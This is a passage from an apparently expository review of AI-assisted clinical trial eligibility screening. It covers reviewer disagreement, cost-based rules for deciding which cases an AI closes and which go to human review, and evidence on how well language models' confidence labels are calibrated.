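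The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the rules would work for real patients. Three LLMs wrote the cases, each two or three sentences long, from the same seven criteria that Kern had used to build the rules. Real records are long and contain contradictions, and a typical phase I protocol has 60 or more criteria. Kern also corrected the rules before the final evaluation, which used the same cases. In one set of 30, more than half of the results had disagreed with the answer key because the rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", which any oncologist would have understood. The correction was sensible, but real notes will contain many more phrases that nobody has anticipated. Kern describes the result as a proof of concept.

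The email step also helps with only some of the five sources. It can be used to request missing information or to ask an investigator to rule on a vague criterion. But if the LLM extracts the wrong bilirubin value, the rules will apply that value without triggering a query.

The test also leaves open how quickly investigators would reply, because all the replies came within a day from the person who had built the system. Kern cites evidence that when processing took 48 hours after a scan showed a cancer progressing, 20% of patients had started another treatment before the trial notification arrived. TrialTriage also allows investigators 48 hours to reply. Kern suggests that future versions send the query to a coordinator at the same time, which seems an easy improvement.

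### How often experts disagree

Experts can disagree about a patient's eligibility even when they have the same facts. In *Understanding variations in patient screening and recruitment*, Hilton, Buckley and colleagues (2016) gave the same 20 patient descriptions, mostly based on real referral letters, to all 11 nurses and doctors who were screening women for a trial of tests before incontinence surgery. The screeners were unanimous on only 7. One considered 45% of the women potentially eligible, while four others put the figure at 75% or 80%. The majority view matched that of the protocol's authors every time. Measured against it, 34 of the 220 judgements were wrong, and 20 of those were rejections of women who should have gone forward.

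Most of the screeners' comments were about missing information. The trial required supervised pelvic floor training, which many letters did not mention. Some screeners would have invited the woman anyway or called her to ask, while others assumed she had not done the training. In effect, they applied different rules for missing information, and nobody had told them which to use.

Reviewers agreed more in studies where they had a written rule for this. The studies below report agreement as Cohen's kappa, except Kern's, which uses a version for more than two people. Kappa was only 0.54 for n2c2, the benchmark that Wornow and colleagues used.

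| Study | Reviewers | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haddad and colleagues | Two coordinators, each against the original reviewer | 38 breast cancer patients | 0.60 and 0.77 |
| *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* | Two oncologists | 341 patient-trial pairs | 0.83 |
| Miklitz and colleagues | Two clinicians | 99 memory clinic reports | 0.84 |
| Kern | Five clinicians | 30 short synthetic cases | 0.91 |

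Reviewers in the last three studies had instructions for treating missing data. That may explain part of the difference, although the cases also varied in difficulty and Kern's were very short. Such instructions can also determine what counts as a mistake. One of Kern's cases, much like Mrs. Novak's, described the patient's daily functioning but gave no ECOG score. One of the five reviewers marked the patient eligible, which counted as a mistake because the instructions classed anything vague or non-numeric as ambiguous. In a clinic, inferring eligibility from that description might be considered good judgement.

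Other disagreements arose because the clinicians in Bonn overlooked a missing cognitive test score or a patient's Crohn's disease. They also differed on what counted as the remains of an old stroke on a brain scan, a question of wording that a ruling could settle.

### What disagreement does to the reference standard

An AI system can only be as accurate on paper as the answers used to score it. Suppose the reference standard is wrong in 5% of yes-or-no cases. A perfect system would then score 95%. A system that is really right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the reference, would score

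0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.905

or about 90.5%, because it also gets credit when it makes the same mistake as the experts. In Bonn, the two clinicians matched their own later consensus in 91.9% and 93.9% of cases, and the LLM matched it in 93.9%. With only 99 patients, a better model would have had little room to show it.

Averages can also hide where a system is weak. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) compared AI models with radiologists on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. Across all the images, a weak model did not differ significantly from the radiologists. But the models fell furthest behind on images where agreement among the labellers was high. Both the models and the radiologists scored poorly on disputed images, which narrowed the gap between their averages. In the same way, an eligibility study with many ambiguous cases could make a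 mediocre system look as good as a coordinator.

Reporting results separately for agreed and disputed cases would help, but many studies reduce the experts' answers to a single label. In the TrialGPT evaluation, Jin and colleagues accepted any label that two of three annotators chose and held a discussion only if all three differed, so a two-to-one vote counted the same as a unanimous one. The low agreement on cases that TrialGPT 2.0 labelled "Possible Match" (27 of 59) suggests that such splits may be concentrated in the cases meant for expert review. Publishing the individual votes would take almost no effort and let others check whether experts disagree on the cases an AI marks as uncertain.

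## Where should the line between automatic handling and review be drawn?

AI screening systems usually give each patient a score, so someone has to choose two limits. The system rejects patients below the lower limit, accepts those above the upper one as matches, and sends those in between, the review band, to an expert to decide. The idea has a long history in machine learning, but *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that people deploying these systems still need practical guidance on setting the limits. A good starting point is to compare the consequences of accepting, rejecting and reviewing a case.

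### The cost rule

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Engineers call this the "reject option", where "reject" means referring the case for review, not turning away a patient. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule in a form that works for any set of losses (the penalties assigned to each outcome, including review). The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and refers the case if that loss is higher than the loss from a review.

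For eligibility, let p be the probability that the patient is eligible. Let a be the cost of a false rejection, b the cost of a false match, and c the cost of a review. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Reject the patient | p × a |
| Accept the patient | (1 − p) × b |
| Send the case to a reviewer | c |

Rejecting has a lower expected loss than review when p × a is less than c, which means p < c/a. Accepting has a lower expected loss than review when (1 − p) × b is less than c, which means p > 1 − c/b. Review has the lowest expected loss between those limits.

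If we assign a loss of 1 to a review, 50 to a false rejection and 5 to a false match, the limits are 1/50 = 0.02 and 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. The table applies them to four invented patients.

| Patient | p | Reject | Accept | Review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 84, over the age limit | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 1 | Reject |
| Probably had a recent heart attack | 0.05 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 1 | Review |
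| Mrs. Novak, with no ECOG score | 0.60 | 30 | 2.0 | 1 | Review |
| Every criterion clearly documented | 0.95 | 47.5 | 0.25 | 1 | Accept |

The AI gives the second patient a 95% probability of being ineligible, but a reviewer should still see her, because missing an eligible patient is so much worse than adding a review. It gives the fourth patient a 95% probability of being eligible, and she can go through without review. The limits are symmetrical only if both errors are equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes that case. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a review a penalty of 0.2, the system decides automatically only when the probability of either answer is above 80%.

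If experts quickly verify every confident match, as Leach and colleagues propose, the upper limit only separates quick checks from full reviews. The lower limit still determines which patients' records nobody opens, so it deserves more care.

### Choosing the costs

The costs only need to be right relative to each other. If a review takes ten minutes, a = 50 means that missing an eligible patient is as bad as losing a little over eight hours of staff time. A hospital can get a rough minimum for a from its own practice. At the Texas centre studied by Syed and colleagues, even a perfect screener would have read 13.5 charts for each eligible patient. A hospital that considers this worthwhile must value finding an eligible patient at 13.5 reviews or more. Using that minimum instead of 50 would raise the lower limit from 0.02 to 0.074.

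In the study by Rich and colleagues, even the 35 patients with the lowest scores included 2 matches, or about 6%. Reading their records is worthwhile only if missing a match is worse than doing about 17 reviews.

The band widens as c falls and narrows as it rises. If the 43-second review at Memorial Sloan Kettering replaced a ten-minute one, c would fall to about 0.07 and the limits would move to 0.001 and 0.99. With these penalties for errors, the band disappears once c exceeds about 4.5. The system would then accept everyone with a p above 0.09 and reject the rest.

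All of these figures assume that p is correct, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when it isn't.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to withhold treatment, order a test or treat without testing. The test corresponds to the reviewer in eligibility screening. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two limits for this choice that account for test errors. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains these limits as the points of indifference between testing and ruling the disease out, and between testing and starting treatment.

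Let Se be the reviewer's sensitivity and Sp the reviewer's specificity. A review now costs c plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes:

c + p(1 − Se)a + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)b

Setting this equal to the cost of rejecting gives the lower limit, and setting it equal to the cost of accepting gives the upper one:

lower = (c + (1 − Sp)b) ÷ (Se·a + (1 − Sp)b)

upper = (Sp·b − c) ÷ (Sp·b + (1 − Se)a)

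*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the equivalent formulas for medical tests. With the same costs as before, the limits are:

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Very good | 95% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Good | 90% | 95% | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Screener in the Texas study | 36% | 98% | 0.06 | 0.11 |

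The upper limit falls quickly because a reviewer who sometimes rejects eligible patients does the most damage among patients who probably qualify. With the "good" reviewer, sending Mrs. Novak's case for review would result in an average loss of 4.1 units, compared with 2 for accepting her without review. The hospital should therefore call her and let formal screening determine whether she is eligible. Alternatively, reviewers could reject a patient only when they find a criterion she clearly fails, and pass on everyone else. This would raise their sensitivity but produce more false matches, which do less harm than missing eligible patients.

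Review is worse than no review if the reviewer makes too many mistakes. With these costs, no patient's case is worth reviewing unless the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 122%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) calculated a similar break-even point for an environmental application, where a missed case cost 100 times as much as a review and a false alarm 3 times as much. The calculated break-even accuracy was about 93%, and in the experiment it fell between 90% and 95%.

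### Error against automation rate

Hospitals that do not want to put a number on the harm of missing a patient can instead set a target for the error rate or the workload. To see which targets are achievable, they can rank past cases from most to least certain, let the AI close a growing share of them, and plot the error rate among the closed cases against the automation rate.

Franc and colleagues compared three ways of setting the line: minimising total expected loss, maximising the automation rate while keeping errors below a target, and minimising errors at a fixed automation rate. They proved that the best strategy in all three is to calculate the expected loss from the AI's best answer for each case and review the cases where that loss exceeds a cut-off. The three differ only in how the designer finds the cut-off.

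The proof also covers ties, which are common when language models label their certainty "low", "medium" or "high". If staff can review 100 cases and 150 share the label at the cut-off, the optimal rule chooses among those 150 at random. A finer score would be more useful if the extra detail were informative.

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the curve in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*. Their system read clinic notes about children with epilepsy in Uganda and predicted which drugs the doctor had prescribed. They developed it on some of the patients in cohort A and tested it on the rest of that cohort and on a separate cohort B.

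| Share of cases the AI handles | Agreement with the doctor, cohort A | Agreement with the doctor, cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

These averages make extra automation look safer than it is. In cohort B, going from the most confident quarter of cases to the most confident half lowers agreement only from 99% to 95%, but agreement on the added cases is just 91%. In the remaining half, it is 55%. The decision to automate more cases should depend on accuracy on the cases being added, since the others are already automated.

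The same cut-off can produce different workloads in different places. In cohort A, 33% of cases had a confidence of at least 0.90, compared with 40% in cohort B. Rajesh and colleagues chose their cut-offs on the test data to illustrate the trade-off, and write that a clinic would have to fix its cut-off before use and monitor it as its patients change. Agreement with the doctor is a weaker standard than correctness, because prescriptions in these clinics partly reflect which drugs are available and affordable.

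Choosing a point on the curve by its shape can hide a judgement about how to weigh errors against review work. In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify lung nodules as benign or malignant and passed uncertain cases to a specialised image model. They set the cut-off at the curve's "elbow", the point where further automation starts to reduce accuracy noticeably faster. The language model classified 76.5% of cases without passing them on, and the combined system was 86.9% accurate, compared with 85.1% for the image model alone.

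That is a good result for a system that needed no image analysis in three quarters of cases. However, with the limit set at the elbow, the language model could call a nodule benign when the estimated chance of cancer was as high as 22%. Under the cost rule, this makes sense only if missing a cancer is no more than about 4.5 times as bad as a referral. The image model is cheap to run, so most hospitals would probably want a much lower limit. The test also left out nodules that radiologists had rated as ambiguous, which are the cases a review band is meant to catch.

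### When staff time is limited

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is available for every case in the band. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes the alternative, in which people can review only a limited number of cases, and notes that Chow had solved both versions of the problem by 1957.

A hospital can handle a shortage by treating reviews as more expensive than they are, raising c until the number of cases in the band fits the available hours. With a = 50, b = 5 and a perfect reviewer, the band shrinks as follows:

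| Effective cost of a review | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The band narrows toward 0.09, the probability of eligibility at which accepting and rejecting a patient have the same expected cost. A busy reviewer should therefore start with patients who have about a 9% chance of being eligible. The AI's predictions are most uncertain for patients at 50%, but these patients can go on to formal screening at a modest expected cost of 2.5 units. Reviewing one of them saves the same amount as reviewing a patient at 5%. Sorting the queue by uncertainty would wrongly put patients at 50% ahead of those at 9%.

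*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that each additional review saves no more than the one before it, so the first hours of staff time are at least as valuable as later ones. It also proves that cases selected under a small review budget remain selected under a larger one, so a hospital that hires another coordinator can extend the list without reordering it.

The downside of reviewing a case can also change from day to day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats it as depending on the queue, since a new case has to wait behind those already there. In oncology, a patient may start another treatment during the wait, so the band of cases sent to review should be narrower on days with a backlog. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets a minimum and a maximum workload for reviewers and lets their accuracy vary with how much work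 they have already done.

### Learning to defer

The formulas above use the same reviewer sensitivity and specificity for every case, but real reviewers are better at some cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the system accounts for the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses when deciding which cases to pass on.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. A system that relied only on the model's certainty would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer even when it is uncertain. They also proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the expert's expected loss is the same for every case, as it would be with a perfect expert.

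Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that if all errors count equally and the expert's time is not counted, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. The invented figures below compare this rule with one that sends a case to review whenever the AI's confidence is below 90%.

| Case | AI right | Reviewer right | Review if the AI is unsure | Review if the reviewer is likelier to be right |
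|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOG score missing, but the coordinator can call the oncologist | 60% | 95% | Review | Review |
| "Significant heart disease", with no ruling on what it means | 60% | 55% | Review | AI answers |
| Heart attack absent from the notes, but known to the patient's own clinic | 92% | 99% | AI answers | Review |

In the second case, a review takes time and slightly lowers accuracy, and a ruling from the trial team would be more useful. In the third, the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. Both papers allow for such outside knowledge, which is common in screening because staff can call people. Mozannar and Sontag's rule would send far too many cases to review if the expert were only slightly better than the AI on most of them, but a designer can add a penalty for using the expert's time.

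To learn such a rule, the system needs past cases with the patient's data, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag train the model with "defer" as an extra possible answer, so that it can focus on cases the expert gets wrong. A hospital that buys a finished language model can't retrain it this way, but it can train a separate component to decide when to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* also describes this approach.

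Collecting the data is the harder problem. The Texas screener's 4 successes and 7 failures are too few to show which kinds of patients that screener tends to miss. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that their mistakes follow common patterns. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag's used a mixture of human and simulated experts, but none involved trial screening. For now, a hospital could more simply measure its reviewers' accuracy separately for each source of uncertainty, such as missing facts and vague criteria.

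### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible answers. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to language models answering medical exam questions. For eligibility, a simple version would work like this:

1. Take a group of past patients whose eligibility is known, and run the AI on them.
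2. Give each patient a score of 1 minus the probability that the AI assigned to the correct answer.
3. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for the size of the group.
4. For a new patient, keep every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If only one answer remains, "eligible" or "ineligible", the AI closes the case. If both or neither remain, the case goes to an expert. For new patients drawn from the same population as the past ones, the remaining answers will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, even one whose probabilities are badly wrong, although a bad model will often leave both answers.

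The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it is weak when few of them qualify. In the Texas study, a system that labelled every patient ineligible would have met the 90% target while missing every eligible patient.

The 90% figure also applies to all patients together, not separately to the cases that the AI closes. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients get both answers. Those 400 sets always include the correct answer, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the 600 patients handled automatically, an error rate of about 17%.

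Calibrating separately for eligible and ineligible patients fixes the first problem. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) combines this version with the cost of review and the reviewer's error rate. But to guarantee that 98% of eligible patients keep "eligible" in their set, a hospital needs to calibrate on at least 49 past eligible patients. With only 11, as in the Texas study, it could guarantee this only by never ruling anyone out.

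A set with several answers also does not reliably indicate that a fact is missing. Machcha and colleagues found that removing key details from the exam questions raised the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did.

### Applying the rule to a real study

Syed and colleagues published enough detail to test the cost rule on data from real patients. Their adapted TrialGPT gave each patient a total score of up to 3, and they counted a score of 2 or more as a match. The share of patients in each score range who turned out to be eligible gives a rough estimate of p, though the score itself isn't a probability.

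| Score | Patients | Eligible | Estimated p | Cost rule (limits 0.02 and 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 94 | 0 | 0 | Reject |
| 1 to just under 2 | 43 | 2 | 0.05 | Review |
| 2 to 3 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | Review |

Both eligible patients the system missed scored about 1.7, so a review band from 1 to 2 would have included them, along with 41 ineligible patients. It would have missed all three false matches, which scored 2 or more. The top group also narrowly qualifies for review under the rule, but it has only 12 patients, so its true p could easily be above 0.80.

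The next table shows the total cost of several policies, using the same prices as before. The study's screener had used the usual manual method to assess the 55 patients who scored 1 or more, so the last row shows what happened when a person decided those cases.

| Policy | Reviews | Eligible patients missed | False matches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, cut-off at 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 115 |
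| Perfect reviewer, scores 1 to 2 | 43 | 0 | 3 | 58 |
| Perfect reviewer, scores 1 to 3 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Perfect reviewer, everyone | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 |
| Reviewer as accurate as the screener, scores 1 to 2 | 43 | 1.3 (expected) | 3.9 (expected) | 126 |
| The screener's actual decisions, scores 1 to 3 | 55 | 7 | 1 | 410 |

Compared with no review, the band halves the total cost if the reviewer is perfect, but raises it slightly if the reviewer is only as accurate as the study's screener. The band lowers the total cost only if the reviewer recognises more than about 48% of eligible patients, and the screener recognised 36%. The 36% comes from one person and 11 patients, so the true rate could be from 15% to 65%. A reviewer who sees the AI's evidence might also do better. But Syed and colleagues write that manual reviewers tended to exclude borderline cases, and both of the missed patients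 were borderline.

Another possible remedy is to lower the cut-off slightly. A cut-off just below 1.7 would have included both patients without review. Under these costs, it would do better than even a perfect reviewer of the 1-to-2 band if it admitted no more than 8 of the 41 ineligible patients in that band, and better than the original cut-off if it admitted fewer than 20.

Any new limits would need testing on other patients, because these were chosen with the patients' eligibility already known. None of the 94 patients rejected automatically was eligible, but the group is too small to show that the true share of eligible patients is below the 2% limit. If the share were 3%, a group of 94 would still contain no eligible patients about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that it is below 2%, the hospital would need to check about 150 low-scoring patients and find no one eligible.

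## Can the AI's certainty labels be trusted?

The cost rule treats the AI's score as a true probability. If answers that an AI labels 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, too many wrong answers will go through without review. A language model's own labels are often overconfident in this way, especially when a fact is missing from the record. Labels based on how experts decided similar cases did much better in a recent simulation, but a hospital has to collect those decisions first.

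### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a coordinator checks 200 of the AI's answers on individual criteria, all labelled "high" certainty, and finds 180 correct. If the hospital treats "high" as 0.90, the label is well calibrated, because the stated certainty matches the share of correct answers. If the hospital treats it as 0.99, the label is overconfident by 9 percentage points. Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that overconfident labels let errors through with too little scrutiny, while underconfident ones send reviewers cases that the AI could have handled.

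The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated certainty, often ten of them, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − stated certainty|

Suppose the AI also labelled 100 answers "medium", which the hospital treats as 0.70, and 55 of them were correct. The gap is 0 for "high" and 0.15 for "medium", so the ECE is (200/300 × 0) + (100/300 × 0.15) = 0.05.

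A good average can hide a serious problem, so *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) also reports the largest gap in any group, which would be 0.15 here. Even that measure would not reveal the problem in the next table, which breaks down the 200 "high" labels in two ways.

| "High" labels, treated as 0.90 | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
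| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Age and blood values | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| Diagnosis | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| ECOG score | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Answers of "met" | 170 | 160 | 94% |
| Answers of "not met" | 30 | 20 | 67% |

The "high" labels add nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE), even though 16 of the 40 answers about ECOG scores are wrong. Calculating the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each of the three types of criterion would give an ECE of 0.12 for the same 200 answers. A third of the "not met" answers are also wrong, and on an inclusion criterion each of these errors could exclude an eligible patient.

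Accuracy varies in the same way in real systems. Users' frequent disagreement with the Inato tool's exclusions suggested this, and Fang and colleagues found that TrialGPT 2.0 matched the experts' label for 89% of 900 patient-trial pairs, but for fewer than half of the possible matches.

Discrimination is the separate question of whether right answers get higher labels than wrong ones. An AI that is right 90% of the time and labels every answer 0.90 has an ECE of zero, but a reviewer cannot use its labels to choose which answers to check. The common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher label than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for labels that carry no information and 1 for a perfect ranking.

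*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between calibration and ranking in small models that answer questions about medical images. One existing method was well calibrated (ECE 0.050) but ranked answers poorly (AUROC 0.693), because it placed most labels near the model's average accuracy. The paper's own method was less well calibrated (ECE 0.184) but ranked answers much better (AUROC 0.926), which makes it more useful for choosing which cases to review. A hospital can rescale labels to improve their calibration without changing their order, but rescaling cannot fix a poor ranking.

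### Ways to obtain a certainty label

The simplest way to get a certainty label is to ask the model for one. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a version in which the model is given the question and its own answer, then rates its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate its confidence in its judgements about cancer treatment histories, and 96% of the ratings were 8 or higher out of 10.

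A little evidence comes from trial matching itself. *Evaluation of large language models for automated clinical trial matching in oncology* (Desai, McNeeley and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 19 common eligibility questions. The two best models commonly reported confidence above 0.90, and the larger was more confident than the smaller in ambiguous cases. The conference abstract does not report how often those confident answers were right, so the extra confidence may have been justified.

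Older models reported almost as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them and found a mean confidence of 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Newer models can do much better on ordinary questions. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 answered 83% of 500 medical exam questions correctly and reported an average confidence of 81%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040. But good calibration on exam questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on a specialised task. When Oni and colleagues combined GPT-5-mini's ratings for the treatment histories into one score per patient, the ECE was 0.278.

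*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tested models on choosing papers for literature reviews. Models that found nearly all the relevant papers often had some of the poorest calibration. A trial team that picks a prescreening model for its sensitivity could therefore end up with one whose certainty labels are especially unreliable.

A second method uses token probabilities. A language model writes in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the model can answer only "A" for eligible or "B" for ineligible, software can read the probability of each. In a variant called P(True), the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true".

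These numbers may not be available. OpenAI did not provide them for GPT-5 when Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested it. They can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the answer options. In *TrialJev*, Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model with no task-specific training on 6,975 pairs of patient and trial. It chose "eligible" for 0.3% of pairs with the lettered options in one order and for 99.5% in the other, so its probabilities mostly reflected a preference for one letter. Across the models the team tested after training on similar pairs, swapping the letters changed only 2% to 5% of answers.

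Repeated sampling doesn't need the model's internal probabilities. The system asks the same question several times and counts how often it gets the same answer. This multiplies the computation required, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) compared stated confidence and token probabilities with a related check, which tested whether GPT-4o's judgements stayed consistent under different assumptions. Consistency had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on all three datasets, but it still ranged from 0.17 to 0.30. GPT-4o is an old model, so the order of the methods matters more than the exact values.

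A system can also compare answers from different models. In the literature-screening study, pairing two models improved calibration considerably. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no answers. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of answers, and only about 1.2% of those will be wrong. If they share half their errors, they will agree on 90%, and 5.6% of those will be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found that averaging up to five related models was no more accurate than using the best single one. Omar and colleagues warn that combining models with the same calibration fault may amplify it.

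Models that choose between fixed options, as Jev does, can give a probability for each one. Tang and Chen trained two versions of a medical image model, one that wrote its answers and one that scored the options. Scoring reduced the gap between stated and observed probabilities by a factor of 9 to 126 in three of four kinds of task, with similar accuracy. But a special output layer may not be necessary. Ibrahim and colleagues' eligibility model with such a layer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.089, while a version they trained to choose between the letters A and B had an ECE of 0.028.

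### When the record lacks a fact

A model that is well calibrated on complete records can be badly overconfident on incomplete ones. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first added warnings that the clinical information might be incomplete. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed much, which was arguably reasonable because the questions still contained everything needed to answer them.

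The second test replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69, far less than its accuracy, and its ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.600. GPT-4o chose the option more often, 38% of the time, but 43% of its answers were wrong with a stated confidence above 0.8, compared with 19% for GPT-5. This test is only loosely comparable to a missing ECOG score, because the patient's details were all still there and a model that picks the closest remaining option may be doing what exams usually reward.

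Machcha and colleagues removed key details from the questions themselves, so their study is closer to the problem in trial screening. Human annotators judged that declining to answer was appropriate in about 78% of the altered cases they reviewed. The model declined in only 13% of the cases where declining was appropriate. When it declined, it was right 71% of the time. These percentages are rough, because they would fit a sample as small as 49 cases, with the model right in 5 of the 7 it declined. Turning on a "thinking" mode in the Qwen models made them slightly less likely to decline.

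Both studies used exam questions, and the best current models are newer than any they tested. A hospital should therefore measure the fault in its own system instead of assuming these rates apply. Fang and colleagues designed a suitable test for TrialGPT 2.0. They took 100 patient-trial pairs and made two altered versions of each patient summary, one without a fact that eligibility depended on and one without an irrelevant detail. If the certainty labels are useful, certainty should fall in the first version and stay about the same in the second.

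TrialGPT 2.0 also gives separate scores for how well the patient fits the trial and whether there is enough information to judge. Mrs. Novak, who meets seven criteria but has no ECOG score, could reasonably get a high fit score and a low confidence score, and a single combined score would hide that difference.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a diagnosis may fit everything a patient has reported so far without there being enough information to confirm it. The researchers tested 27 ways of estimating confidence on 583 cases, showing the model between 1% and 100% of the patient's information. No type of method was reliable throughout. Some that relied on asking the model did better on doctor-patient dialogues but markedly worse on exam cases.

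The paper's own method looks up what is typical of the proposed diagnosis, then lists which findings support it, which contradict it and which are missing. With Llama 3.1 on one dataset, its AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. This idea should be easier to apply to trial screening, because the protocol already lists the required facts. Software can mark a criterion as open whenever the fact it requires is missing, regardless of the model's confidence.

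### Learning from past expert decisions

Oni and colleagues, who work at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, based their certainty labels on expert decisions. Their task was to count a patient's lines of therapy, the successive stages of cancer treatment. Many trials limit how many lines a patient may have had. Counting them is difficult because a pause in treatment can be a planned break or the end of a line, and the reason often isn't in the patient's record.

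Their method, evidence-calibrated selection, works in rounds:

1. An LLM judges whether each change in a patient's drugs started a new line.
2. Software groups similar changes, such as the same drugs resuming after a gap.
3. Clinicians review a batch of patients, and the software counts how they decided each kind of change and how often they overturned the LLM.
4. The software uses those counts to estimate the chance that each remaining answer is wrong, and clinicians next review the patients with the least support.
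5. Completed decisions go into the LLM's instructions as precedents.

For each kind of answer, the estimate is:

chance of error = (answers overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (answers checked + 4)

The starting estimate comes from how clinicians usually decide that kind of change. Suppose they have reviewed ten cases in which the same drugs resumed after a gap and called four of them new lines. The method adds one to the count of new lines and two to the total, which gives 5/12, or 0.42. If the LLM calls another such case a new line, the starting estimate of error is 1 − 0.42, or 0.58. This estimate is weighted as four checks. If clinicians have checked five answers of this kind and overturned three, the chance of error is (3 + 4 × 0.58) ÷ 9, or about 0.59. The label is 1 − 0.59, or 0.41, even if the LLM rated itself 9 out of 10. The starting estimate matters less as the number of checks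 grows.

A patient's score is the product of the labels for all the changes in her treatment. This is necessary because a few wrong answers can affect many patients. GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 56 of 780 changes, but about three in ten patients had at least one change that it got wrong.

The team simulated the process on 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose histories clinicians had already reviewed. Residual error is the share of all patients who were left unreviewed in the simulation and had at least one wrong answer.

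| Who is reviewed first | Share reviewed to reach 5% residual error | Unreviewed patients fully correct after 28% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| Lowest LLM confidence | 62.2% | 77.7% |
| Least support from expert decisions | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| Only patients with errors (ideal) | 29.8% | 93.6% |

Evidence-calibrated selection needed 28% less review than selection by the LLM's own confidence and 46% less than random selection. Its expected calibration error was 0.058, compared with 0.278 for the LLM's ratings. Among unreviewed patients with an evidence-calibrated score below 0.5, 62% had an error, compared with 24% of those with an LLM score below 0.5.

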